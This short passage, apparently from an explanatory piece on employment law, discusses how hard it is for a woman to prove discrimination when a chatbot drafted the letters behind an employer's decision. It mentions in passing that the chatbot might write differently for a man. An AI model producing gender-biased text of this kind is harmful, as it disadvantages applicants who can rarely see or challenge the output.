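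Discrimination law applies to an employer's decisions whether or not AI was involved. But a woman who brought a claim would have to link the wording of a letter to the decision, and she would rarely see the letter, let alone the one the same chatbot would have written for a man.
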